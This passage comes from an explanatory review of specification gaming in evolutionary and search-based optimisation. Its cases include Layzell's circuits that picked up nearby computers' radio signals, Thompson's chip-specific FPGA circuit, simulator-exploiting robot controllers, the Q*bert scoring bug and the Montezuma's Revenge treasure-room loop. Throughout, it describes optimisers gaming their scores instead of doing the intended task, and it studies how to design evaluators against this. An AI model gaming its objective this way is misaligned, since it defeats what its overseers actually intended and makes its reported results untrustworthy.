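A check against basic physics can also catch that error. The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's tests carried 88.1 million joules. Energy equals force times distance, so stopping it within 335 metres takes an average braking force of at least 263,000 newtons. If the simulation shows the aircraft stopping with no force on it, something is wrong, and the experimenter can tell without having predicted which line of code would fail. Punch's team could similarly have treated any energy per atom far below that of graphite, carbon's most stable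 form under ordinary conditions, as a probable error.

Isolation protects the evaluator from candidates that run as programs. If each candidate runs in a separate process with its own copy of the input files and no access to the target output, it cannot delete the right answers or change another candidate's score. Lenat's protected code applied the same principle within one program. The process also needs limits on memory and elapsed time, because a limit on processor time alone does not stop a sleeping program. Isolation would not have helped Feldt, because his controllers sent their bad numbers through the output they were supposed to use.

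Many experimenters give a candidate the worst possible score if it crashes, runs out of time or returns an invalid value. The code has to assign that score explicitly. In a penalty system like Feldt's, the total starts at zero, so a program gets a perfect score if a crash prevents the total from being updated. If a target file is missing, the safest response is instead to stop the run, because the fault lies in the evaluator and every score after the deletion is meaningless.

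In a contest between programs, scoring failure as the worst result can create an exploit. The five-in-a-row tournament counted a crash as a lost match, so a program could win by crashing its opponent. Limiting how far a new piece could be placed from the existing ones would have removed this advantage. The opposing programs could also have avoided the crash by storing only the occupied squares, because a piece 22,000 squares away would then take up hardly more memory than an adjacent one.

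## Does gaming occur only where a simulator has bugs?

Many of the best-known exploits, including those of Sims's swimmers, Cheney's soft robots and Feldt's brake controllers, depended on faulty software. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that bad simulators cause gaming. A swimmer in real water gains no free energy by twitching quickly, and a real cable breaks under too much force whatever the computer records. On this view, engineers who build an accurate simulator, or who test every candidate on real equipment, need not worry much about a larger search budget, because there are no bugs for the search to find.

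GenProg's empty lists and Ellefsen's alternating food and poison are already evidence against this view, since neither depended on faulty physics. A sceptic could reply that those tests were carelessly designed. Evolved hardware is a fairer test of the view because it involves no simulator. A computer still runs the evolutionary algorithm, but it sets up each candidate as a physical circuit and measures what the circuit does.

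### A circuit evolved on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit an engineer can change after manufacture by writing new bits to its memory. The chip holds a grid of identical cells, and the bits determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it exchanges signals with. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip. Adrian Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a chip with 4,096 cells. Each cell took 18 bits to specify, so a genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, and there were about 10⁵⁴² possible genotypes.

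The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock or a few external components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

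To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and averaged the output voltage during each burst. Fitness was the difference between the two tones' averages. A circuit that copied its input to its output should have scored zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. However, the electronic integrator that did the averaging responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson's correction factors imply that it read about 0.7% higher for the slower one. Without the correction, copying got a small score, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson rescaled the readings so that copying scored zero. The experiment used real hardware instead of a simulator, but evolution could still exploit a fault in the measuring equipment.

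The search used a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, and took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best one was basically copying its input, and by generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the slower tone only. By generation 2,800 the output had reversed, with the faster tone giving the high voltage. Either arrangement could score well because the score ignored the sign of the difference between the outputs for the two tones. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

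To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without spoiling the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain free. Some of these 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one of those in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, while fixing the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. These cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, so they probably altered small delays.

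Whenever the input went high, the circuit settled into a fixed state within about 20 billionths of a second and showed no detectable activity until the input fell again. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the fall, the output reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a software simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest that the circuit relied on parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of parts of a chip to store a little electric charge.

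### Did Thompson's circuit game its test?

A circuit that relies on an unintended property of the silicon to keep time is likely to be sensitive to changes in the silicon. During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones pulsed briefly to the wrong voltage.

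He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. Perfect performance returned after another 100 generations, which took 5,000 evaluations, or 2% of the number in the original run. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. The circuit therefore depended on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on, but a little further evolution could adapt it to a new region.

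This was hardly gaming, judged by the intended goal. The circuit did distinguish the tones, and it also handled tones not used during its evolution, giving a steady high output for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one for anything below 1.6 kHz. Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do if it was free to use all the physical behaviour of the silicon, and evolution did use that behaviour. He thought nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

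Thompson mentions that a circuit of this kind might decode data sent over a telephone line, but a company selling such a device would need one design to work on thousands of chips and at different office temperatures. The fitness function did not measure this, because every evaluation took place on the same corner of the same chip. Similarly, the score for Thibault's evolved lens did not account for manufacturing errors. Both solutions did the task as scored but failed to generalize to conditions that the score left out.

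### A radio in place of an oscillator

Paul Layzell's experiment, described in his 2002 paper with Jon Bird, produced a clearer case of gaming. Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could connect plugged-in components in any combination. The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* by Bird, Layzell and colleagues. He plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly alternating voltage by itself. Designers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell wanted to reach a precise frequency, 25 kHz, without capacitors.

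The fitness function, in slightly simplified notation, was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the amplitude (size) of the output signal, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The fraction is the lowest measured frequency divided by the highest, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and less for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is on target. The equipment took 20 samples over two thousandths of a second.

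Layzell rewarded amplitude separately because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so when he rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. Rewarding any output, even noise, gave the early generations something to improve. A circuit might also pick up hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 cycles per second, so he credited any signal at or below 60 cycles per second only for its amplitude.

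Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the others produced circuits that scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that a sensitive receiver needs. A circuit's output voltage rose when someone held a hand near it and fell again if that person was earthed.

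The formula shows why a borrowed signal could score so well. The frequency meter gave 3 volts at the target frequency, so if the score used the same volts throughout, a perfectly steady signal on target would earn 3 points for frequency. The radio circuits' outputs were only 10 to 50 thousandths of a volt, which would add at most 0.05 points for amplitude. A radio signal that averaged 24 kHz, and whose lowest frequency during the test was nine-tenths of its highest, would earn 0.9 × 24/25 × 3, or about 2.6 points for frequency. The signal had to stay fairly steady for only two thousandths of a second, and the score did not depend on where it came from.

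Unlike Thompson's circuit, which performed its task under narrow conditions, the radios did not perform theirs at all. They produced an alternating voltage only because a nearby computer was already producing one. This exploit required no software fault. The equipment measured amplitude and frequency as intended, but the fitness function did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself. The same set of 20 runs, all using the same fitness function, produced both radios and oscillators, so the outcome depended partly on chance. At most half of the runs ended in a radio, but we can't tell from this rate how more search would have changed it.

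Some of Layzell's other circuits did oscillate but depended on the laboratory in ways he had not intended. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as an electrical path to 0 volts, and they stopped working when he unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. One of these worked again if the computer set its switches afresh, whether the soldering iron was on or off, but not if the computer set them in a different order. Bird and Layzell think it needed an initial electric charge that only one order of switching left behind. These circuits did what Layzell wanted under the conditions of the test, so they resemble Thompson's circuit more than the radios.

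### Does reality offer fewer exploits?

Better isolation may not prevent gaming, because an experimenter shields a circuit from the influences he thinks of, while evolution can use any influence that reaches the circuit and raises the score. A metal enclosure would probably have blocked the radio signals. But Layzell had already guarded against mains hum with good power supplies and extensive filtering, and unplugging the soldering iron still stopped the oscillation.

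Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify every way the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant because simulating everything would take far too long. No one simulating an oscillator would have included the computers on the next desk. They see this as an advantage of real hardware, since they were interested in how new sense organs evolve. They compare the radio to a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew in a chemical solution. Pask rewarded the device with more electric current when it behaved as he wished, and in about half a day it could tell a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100.

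The same argument describes a problem for an engineer who wanted an oscillator. A simulator may contain bugs, but it also limits what a solution can use. Testing on real equipment removes both the bugs and the limit. Whether that leaves more exploits or fewer must depend on the task, and a single comparison between two kinds of experiment could not settle it. The evolved radio does refute the stronger claim that testing on real equipment would end gaming.

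### The gap between simulation and reality

The sceptic's case is strongest in robotics, because evolved controllers that do well in a simulator often do badly on the robot, a difference researchers call the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether a carefully built simulator could prevent such failures in *Noise and The Reality Gap*.

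They simulated the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and fitted the equations for its motors and light sensors to measurements from the real one. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. Each run had 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each. On a real robot the trials alone would have lasted 11 hours, but an obstacle-avoidance run took about 40 minutes on their computer. The saving matters more in longer searches. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, says a typical run takes hundreds of thousands of evaluations. At 40 seconds each, even 100,000 would take 46 days on a real robot.

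Real sensors and motors are noisy, meaning their readings and movements vary at random even when nothing else changes. Jakobi and colleagues ran the simulator with no noise, with the amount measured on the robot, and with twice that amount. They evolved five controllers for each task at each noise level, ran all 30 on the real Khepera, and marked out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average marks were as follows.

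| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best match on both tasks. The evidence is modest, because each average covers only five runs and the researchers assigned the marks themselves. On the lamp task, individual marks ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 6 to 10 with the measured amount. The failures are more informative, because they show what the controllers had come to depend on.

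One controller that evolved without noise avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees. In the simulator it circled the arena forever and scored well. The real robot never turned through quite the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path, and because its network ignored the sensors on one side, it hit things. The controller relied on the simulator's perfect repeatability, which was a regularity in the test, much like Ellefsen's strict alternation of food and poison, rather than a bug in the sense of a wrong equation.

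Adding too much noise to the simulator also created something to exploit. In one controller, a light sensor on each side of the robot drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations occasionally raised both readings enough at once to move the robot forward. The real robot, which had less noise, jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall. It scored 2 out of 10, the lowest mark in the experiment.

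Noise therefore helps only if it removes the reward for relying on something false in the simulation. Suppose a simulator makes a floor slightly too slippery. A controller can adapt to that exact degree of slipperiness and fail on the real floor. If the simulator varies the slipperiness from trial to trial, over a range that includes the true value, a controller that depends on any single value will do badly in most trials. Jakobi and colleagues call this added variation an envelope of noise and found some support for it, which they describe as inconclusive. Jakobi's 1997 article proposed sufficient conditions for a controller to transfer from simulation to reality.

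Better simulation clearly narrows the gap between simulated and real behaviour, as the sceptic would expect. Jakobi and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. Controllers evolved for a very crude model of a Lego robot behaved differently on the real one, while controllers evolved in the manufacturer's own simulator of a larger robot transferred with little loss. But they note that the Khepera robot is probably far easier to simulate than many others, and they expected their approach to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

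Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, accept that the simulator will be imperfect and give the search algorithm information about its limits. Their transferability function uses a description of a solution to score how closely its behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour in reality. Suppose one gait carries a robot 2 metres in simulation by bouncing violently, which the simulator models badly, while another covers 1.5 metres with slow steps, which it models well. A search based only on distance will choose the bouncing gait, but one that also uses the transferability score can choose the slower gait, which may travel further on the real robot.

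This approach guards against solutions that exploit the simulator, but it cannot make up for a poorly chosen real-world test. If the experimenters check the robot only on a smooth laboratory floor, a gait that needs a smooth floor will transfer from simulation to that floor but still fail on grass. Pinville, Koos and colleagues, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that researchers usually assess controllers in only one or a few environments, so good performance elsewhere is not guaranteed.

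### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson planned to broaden his own narrow test by using about ten FPGAs of the same model, from separate manufacturing batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Small heat pumps would keep the chips at different temperatures, and they would run at a range of supply voltages. Each candidate would run on all the chips at once, so the extra tests would not slow the search. Its score would depend on how well it performed under all the conditions. He pursued the same aim in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998).

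Such a test makes the unstated requirement of generality part of the fitness function. How well it does this depends on how the ten results are combined. A circuit that is perfect on nine chips and useless on the tenth scores 90% if the results are averaged, but zero if only the worst result counts. Using the worst result is closer to what the manufacturer needs, but it may make early progress difficult, because a circuit that improves on nine chips gains nothing until it also improves on the tenth. Layzell had a similar problem when he rewarded only true oscillation. He solved it by rewarding amplitude, which helped to produce the radios.

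Thompson was hopeful but did not promise success, since no experimenter can expose a circuit to every combination of conditions. A search can exploit whatever the tested conditions have in common. If Layzell had tested his circuits on ten boards at ten temperatures in the same room, all ten would have been within range of the same computers, and a radio could have passed on every board. To catch it, he would have had to test with the computers' signals blocked, which requires suspecting that they matter.

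## What did large-scale evolution strategies find in Atari games?

Thompson's search took weeks because he had to test every circuit in real time. Searches on old video games can be much larger because hundreds of processors can each run a copy of the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The games also have a built-in score that experimenters can use as the fitness function, although the designers wrote the scoring rules for human players.

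In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy is well suited to parallel computing. They used up to 1,440 parallel workers to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. Each worker could recreate the others' random perturbations from shared seeds, so it only had to send them its own candidate's score. An hour of training with the evolution strategy took about as much computation as a day with A3C, a reinforcement learning method, and produced better results on 23 Atari games and worse results on 28.

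### A simpler strategy on 400 processors

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simpler evolution strategy from the 1970s could do as well on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The player was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It took in four recent screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and made the joystick movement with the highest output.

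The search keeps a single list of parameters, θ, which starts out random. In each iteration the program makes 798 offspring by adding random noise to θ. Offspring *i* has the parameters θ + σε*ᵢ*, where ε*ᵢ* is a list of 1.7 million random numbers and σ is a fixed step size. Each offspring plays the game once. The program then sorts the offspring by score, discards all but the best 50, and moves θ towards a weighted average of their noise:

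θ(new) = θ + σ × (*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise of the best offspring, ε₂ that of the second best, and so on. The weights *w*ⱼ are proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(*j*) and add up to 1. The best offspring gets 8.2% of the weight, the tenth best 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%.

Like Feldt's tournaments, the update uses only the order of the scores, so the top-scoring offspring gets a weight of 8.2% whether it found a bug worth a million points or won by a single point. In Feldt's system, a winning program could pass to the next generation intact. Here the next θ is a blend of 50 offspring, so an exploit is likely to survive only if many similar networks can also perform it. Joel Lehman and three co-authors argued in 2017 that OpenAI's strategy also improves a group of similar networks rather than a single one.

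Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor kept testing the current parameters, θ, while the other 399 each evaluated two offspring per iteration. Because 800 processors could have done this work in half the time, Chrabaszcz and colleagues label the result "5 hours". They also saved the network after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labelled it "1 hour". A run could last thousands of iterations, and every thousand took about 800,000 evaluations. The exact number of evaluations for each game is uncertain, because a network that survives longer takes longer to evaluate.

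They did three runs per game with these settings, then had each resulting network play 30 test games. Each test game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, so that the network didn't always face the same start.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a stack of cubes, and landing on a cube changes its colour. The aim is to change every cube without being caught by an enemy, according to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*. The search found two ways to score without finishing levels.

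One network collected some points at the start and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. The exploit didn't rely on a software bug, so it was a loophole if the intended goal was to complete levels.

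The other exploit used a bug. The network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of the game advancing to the second round, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode reached its time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that it "certainly doesn't look right", although he was not familiar with the Atari version's code.

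The table shows each run's average Q\*bert score over 30 test games, for both the simple strategy and Chrabaszcz and colleagues' own version of OpenAI's strategy.

| | Simple, "1 hour" | Simple, "5 hours" | OpenAI's, "1 hour" | OpenAI's, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring run | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle run | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Lowest-scoring run | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

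Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the scores separately at each budget, so the rows do not follow individual runs. The run that ended at 263,242 may have ranked first, second or third at the earlier stage. The scores still show that one run of the simple strategy got worse, since all three had averaged at least 5,850 after "1 hour" and one ended at 5,137.

The average score of 263,242 is also a poor guide to how the network usually played, because it got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games. The average and the standard deviation of 433,050 are consistent with eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 games of about 6,000. The network therefore exploited the bug in roughly a quarter of its games, and in most of the others it did no better than an ordinary network.

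The search's scoring method may explain this unreliability. Each offspring played only one game per iteration, so a network that triggered the bug occasionally could, with luck, score as well as one that triggered it every time. If every offspring had triggered the bug in 8 games out of 30, about 213 of the 798 would have done so in each iteration, far more than the 50 top scorers the search used. Scoring each offspring on several games would have favoured networks that could repeat the exploit.

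The exploit's score depended partly on the evaluator, which limited each episode to 25,000 steps. That is about 28 minutes of play if each step was one of the network's moves, which normally lasted four frames. If the bug kept producing points at the same rate, doubling the limit would raise the score to nearly two million with no further search.

### Did the longer search produce the bug?

The bug appeared in the test games only after the longer search. At the "1 hour" stage, each network got exactly the same score in all 30 of its test games, so none of them reached the bug. It might take a long search to find because a Q\*bert player first has to complete a level, which requires some of the skill that the experimenters wanted. Feldt's brake controllers, by contrast, exploited their simulator almost at once.

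However, only one of the three runs exploited the bug, and a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1% to 91%. The longer budget also includes the shorter one. If a run had the same small chance of finding the bug in every hour, a discovery within five hours would come after the first hour about 80% of the time. The extra time alone may explain the late discovery, so it is weak evidence that the search became more prone to exploits as it went on.

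The one-in-three rate covers only the Q\*bert runs in the table, which averaged 50 offspring. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six values for the number of offspring averaged, from 10 to 400, and made three runs with each. They describe the bug but don't say how many of the 18 runs found it, or in which run the agent baited the enemy.

Their version of OpenAI's strategy ran for the same amount of time and never averaged more than 12,775. That strategy differs in several ways, including that it uses all the offspring in each update instead of the best 50. But one run in three found the bug with the first strategy and none in three with OpenAI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Salimans and colleagues had themselves reported a Q\*bert score of only 147.5 after an hour, far too low to involve the bug.

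In other games, extra training time often improved ordinary play. Across the eight games, the simple strategy's scores rose significantly between the two budgets in 16 of 24 comparisons. Many runs still spent long periods stuck on poor solutions. In Seaquest, most networks dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. In the racing game Enduro, most kept the car in the middle of the road and bounced off rivals. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe these habits are hard to escape because they are easy to reach and score far better than random play. Like Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers, such networks may play too badly to find the more elaborate exploits.

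The lack of reward clipping may have mattered as much as the budget. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip game rewards, so that a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they thought this drew networks towards valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, the best strategy was to pick up an item that made the player invincible and then wait where new enemies appeared. With clipped rewards, killing an enemy in Q\*bert might be worth no more than changing a cube's colour, which would make baiting enemies less attractive. Clipping would do less to discourage the blinking bug if the bug's points came in many small amounts.

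They also let each episode continue after the player lost a life, to allow strategies that spanned several lives. Baiting depends on this choice, because if the episode had ended at the first death, jumping off the platform would have ended the scoring too. But both evolution strategies played under the same conditions, so neither condition explains why one run found the blinking bug and others did not.

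More runs would help settle the question, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues released their code, but there seems to be no published replication of the Q\*bert bug. The other evolutionary experiments of the time don't settle it either. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, Felipe Petroski Such and others at Uber found in 2017 that a simple genetic algorithm could compete with OpenAI's evolution strategy on Atari games, and that even random search beat carefully designed methods on some games. This suggests that some high scores are easy to find, but it doesn't show how often the searches found exploits.

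### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

Go-Explore gives a much better count, though it is not an evolution strategy. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) based the algorithm on MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive of game situations, chooses one, restores the emulator to that point and explores from there with random moves. If it reaches a new kind of situation, or reaches a known one with a higher score, it saves the result. In the basic version, two situations counted as the same if their screens looked alike after being shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey.

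In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms to collect keys and treasure. The last room of each level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time. A particular sequence of moves triggers a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", which keeps the player in that room indefinitely while gems continue to appear.

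Ecoffet and colleagues ran Go-Explore 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each. It completed the first level in 57 runs, after 640 million frames on average, and in 51 of those 57 (89%) the highest-scoring sequence of moves used the bug. The share of runs that had exploited the bug must have started at zero, because a player has to cross most of the level before reaching the treasure room, and it rose to at least 51% by the end. A larger budget therefore did produce a higher rate of this exploit, at least until most of the runs that could reach the room had done so.

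A stronger version of the search exploited the bug less. Ecoffet and colleagues also gave Go-Explore the player's position, the room, the level and the keys held, and made it favor situations from the highest level reached so far. This version completed the first level after an average of 57.6 million frames, about an eleventh as many as the basic version needed, and all 50 runs completed at least seven levels. None of their highest-scoring sequences used the bug. Staying in the treasure room still earned points, but the search spent most of its effort on later levels, where it could earn more. The result shows that a faster search need not game its score more often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the search budget, because the researchers changed both the information the search used and how it selected situations.

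In the basic version, Ecoffet and colleagues removed the exploits afterwards by discarding every sequence that ended below the highest level in the archive. This worked because the bug traps the player in the room, so a player that reached the next level could not have used the bug on the previous one.

### New bugs from later searches

Montezuma's Revenge remained a standard test for search methods, and in 2026 one of them found another bug. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran many copies of the game in parallel with random moves. Whenever a life was lost in one game, their program replaced that game with a copy of the one with the most points or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. This method reached high scores in a fraction of the frames that Go-Explore needed.

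The bug is in the middle room of each level. If a player holding a key jumps left from a rope and hits the platform where a skull patrols, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump forever. The leader rule put points first, so it favoured players that stayed in this loop. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that compared screen images to recognise the room and the jump, and treated any player that earned points this way as dead.

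Mhammedi and Cohan describe the bug as previously undocumented, although researchers had used the game as a test for years. This is some evidence that more efficient search can find exploits that earlier searches missed. But Mhammedi and Cohan do not report how many of their runs found the bug, and a search that prioritizes points over progress may be especially prone to such loops.

Mhammedi and Cohan did, however, accept another source of repeated points. Some of their best final players walked back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. They allowed this because the reappearing key is a feature of the game, and some levels can't be completed without it. Salimans and Chen had come across the same feature in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). After about 50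 billion frames of reinforcement learning, their player used a reappearing key that they had not known about. This was another surprising result of a long search, but it was not specification gaming.

Stronger players can also run into bugs that lower their scores. The score in Montezuma's Revenge overflows at one million, and the emulator misread this as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, fixed this fault, which would have kept an algorithm from learning to score higher. Another bug stopped players from advancing to the next level on their last life. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because dying carried no penalty, and it often reached the treasure room on its last life. The researchers ended each episode at the first death, so the algorithm could no longer sacrifice lives and arrive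 there on its last one.

Other faults bring no reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the tank game BattleZone could get stuck in a state where more than 20 hours of random moves neither earned a point nor ended the game. One such case was enough to disrupt a whole training run. The researchers found the fault by chance and thought other games probably had similar ones. They recommended ending any episode in which the player earned nothing for five minutes. That rule would not stop the treasure room curse or the blinking platforms, because the player keeps earning points in both.

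## What goes wrong when the opponents or the tests evolve as well?

An Atari game stays the same however long a search plays it, so a network that finds a profitable bug can keep using it. Ellefsen's food and poison also kept alternating until the experimenters noticed the problem. In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other evolving candidates, which may be opponents in a game or the test cases themselves, so the test changes without anyone having to notice a problem. If test cases leave more offspring when they defeat programs, they should soon expose a program's hidden weakness.

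Coevolution also means the experimenter doesn't have to supply a skilled opponent. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, which describes programs that evolved by playing tag against each other, points out the paradox of needing an expert controller in order to evolve one. Players that face a new test each time can't overfit to one fixed expert.

### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. Engineers want networks with as few comparisons as possible. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known network needed 65 comparisons in 1962, and by 1969 mathematicians had cut this to 60. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to match that record by evolution.

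His networks had between 60 and 120 comparisons, and he started them all with the same 32 because most of the best networks known begin that way. He scored each network by the share of a sample of test lists that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred. With 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations, a run could use about 328 million evaluations. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

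Hillis saw two reasons for this. A few fairly good networks took over the population early, and improving on them usually meant making them worse first. Also, after a few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so those tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists that shared a location on a grid with a network, its host. The parasite earned a point for every list that its host failed to sort. When a flawed network spread, parasites that exposed the flaw spread after it, and networks with that flaw then scored worse. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Hillis reports that runs with parasites gave consistently better and faster results. Populations without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but he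 saw no such tendency in populations with them, even after tens of thousands of generations.

Sorting networks suit this method unusually well. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-input network works. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) reports that Hillis ran this complete test on the best network of each generation. A network can only swap numbers, so it cannot pass by discarding them, as GenProg's sorting program did. Coevolution can find inputs that the experimenter forgot, but evolving the test lists would not have caught GenProg's empty output, because new inputs do not add a missing condition to the check.

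### Relative fitness and objective quality

A network's relative fitness was the number of points it earned from its parasite, a score against current opponents. Its objective quality was the share of all 65,536 lists it could sort, which does not depend on its opponents. If the best network sorts 15 of its parasite's 20 lists in one generation and 10 of 20 a hundred generations later, it may have become worse, or the lists may have become harder. In a single population whose members all play each other, the average share of wins is always 50%, counting a draw as half a win, however well the members play.

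Cartlidge therefore considers the usual graph of fitness against time uninformative for coevolution. Objective quality may itself be hard to define. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) suggests that in game playing it may only be possible to approximate objective quality, for example by average performance against a broad range of opponents, and different approximations are possible.

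Watson and Pollack (2001) invented three "number games" in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. A player is a number or a list of numbers, and larger numbers are objectively better. An observer can see both how good each player is and who won each contest, but the algorithm receives only the contest results. Noble describes the simplest version in the lecture slides *Co-evolutionary Design II*. Numbers run from 0 to 100, and two populations of 25 players compete. When each player met 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum.

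### When one side wins everything

When each player met only one opponent, the two populations periodically stopped driving each other towards higher numbers, which researchers call disengagement. Suppose one population has numbers from 40 to 45 and the other from 50 to 55. Every member of the weaker population loses and every member of the stronger one wins, so selection does not favour 45 over 40, or 55 over 50. Both populations then drift at random until some of their numbers overlap again.

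Cartlidge and Bullock made the drift easy to see in *Caring versus Sharing*. They used two populations, hosts and parasites, with 25 players each. Every player was a string of 100 bits that began as all 0s. Each player met five opponents, and the one with more 1s won. Half of the hosts' mutations wrote a 1, compared with three-quarters of the parasites'. Without selection, the hosts would end up with about 50 ones and the parasites with about 75.

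In one run the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between generations 250 and 500. During these periods the parasites beat every host they met, so their relative fitness was perfect even as the objective quality of both populations fell back towards 50 and 75. Progress could restart only if a chance mutation closed the gap between the populations.

Such imbalances are common because one side's task is often easier. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that early in a search like Hillis's, finding a list that is hard to sort is much easier than finding a network that can sort it.

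### Going round in circles

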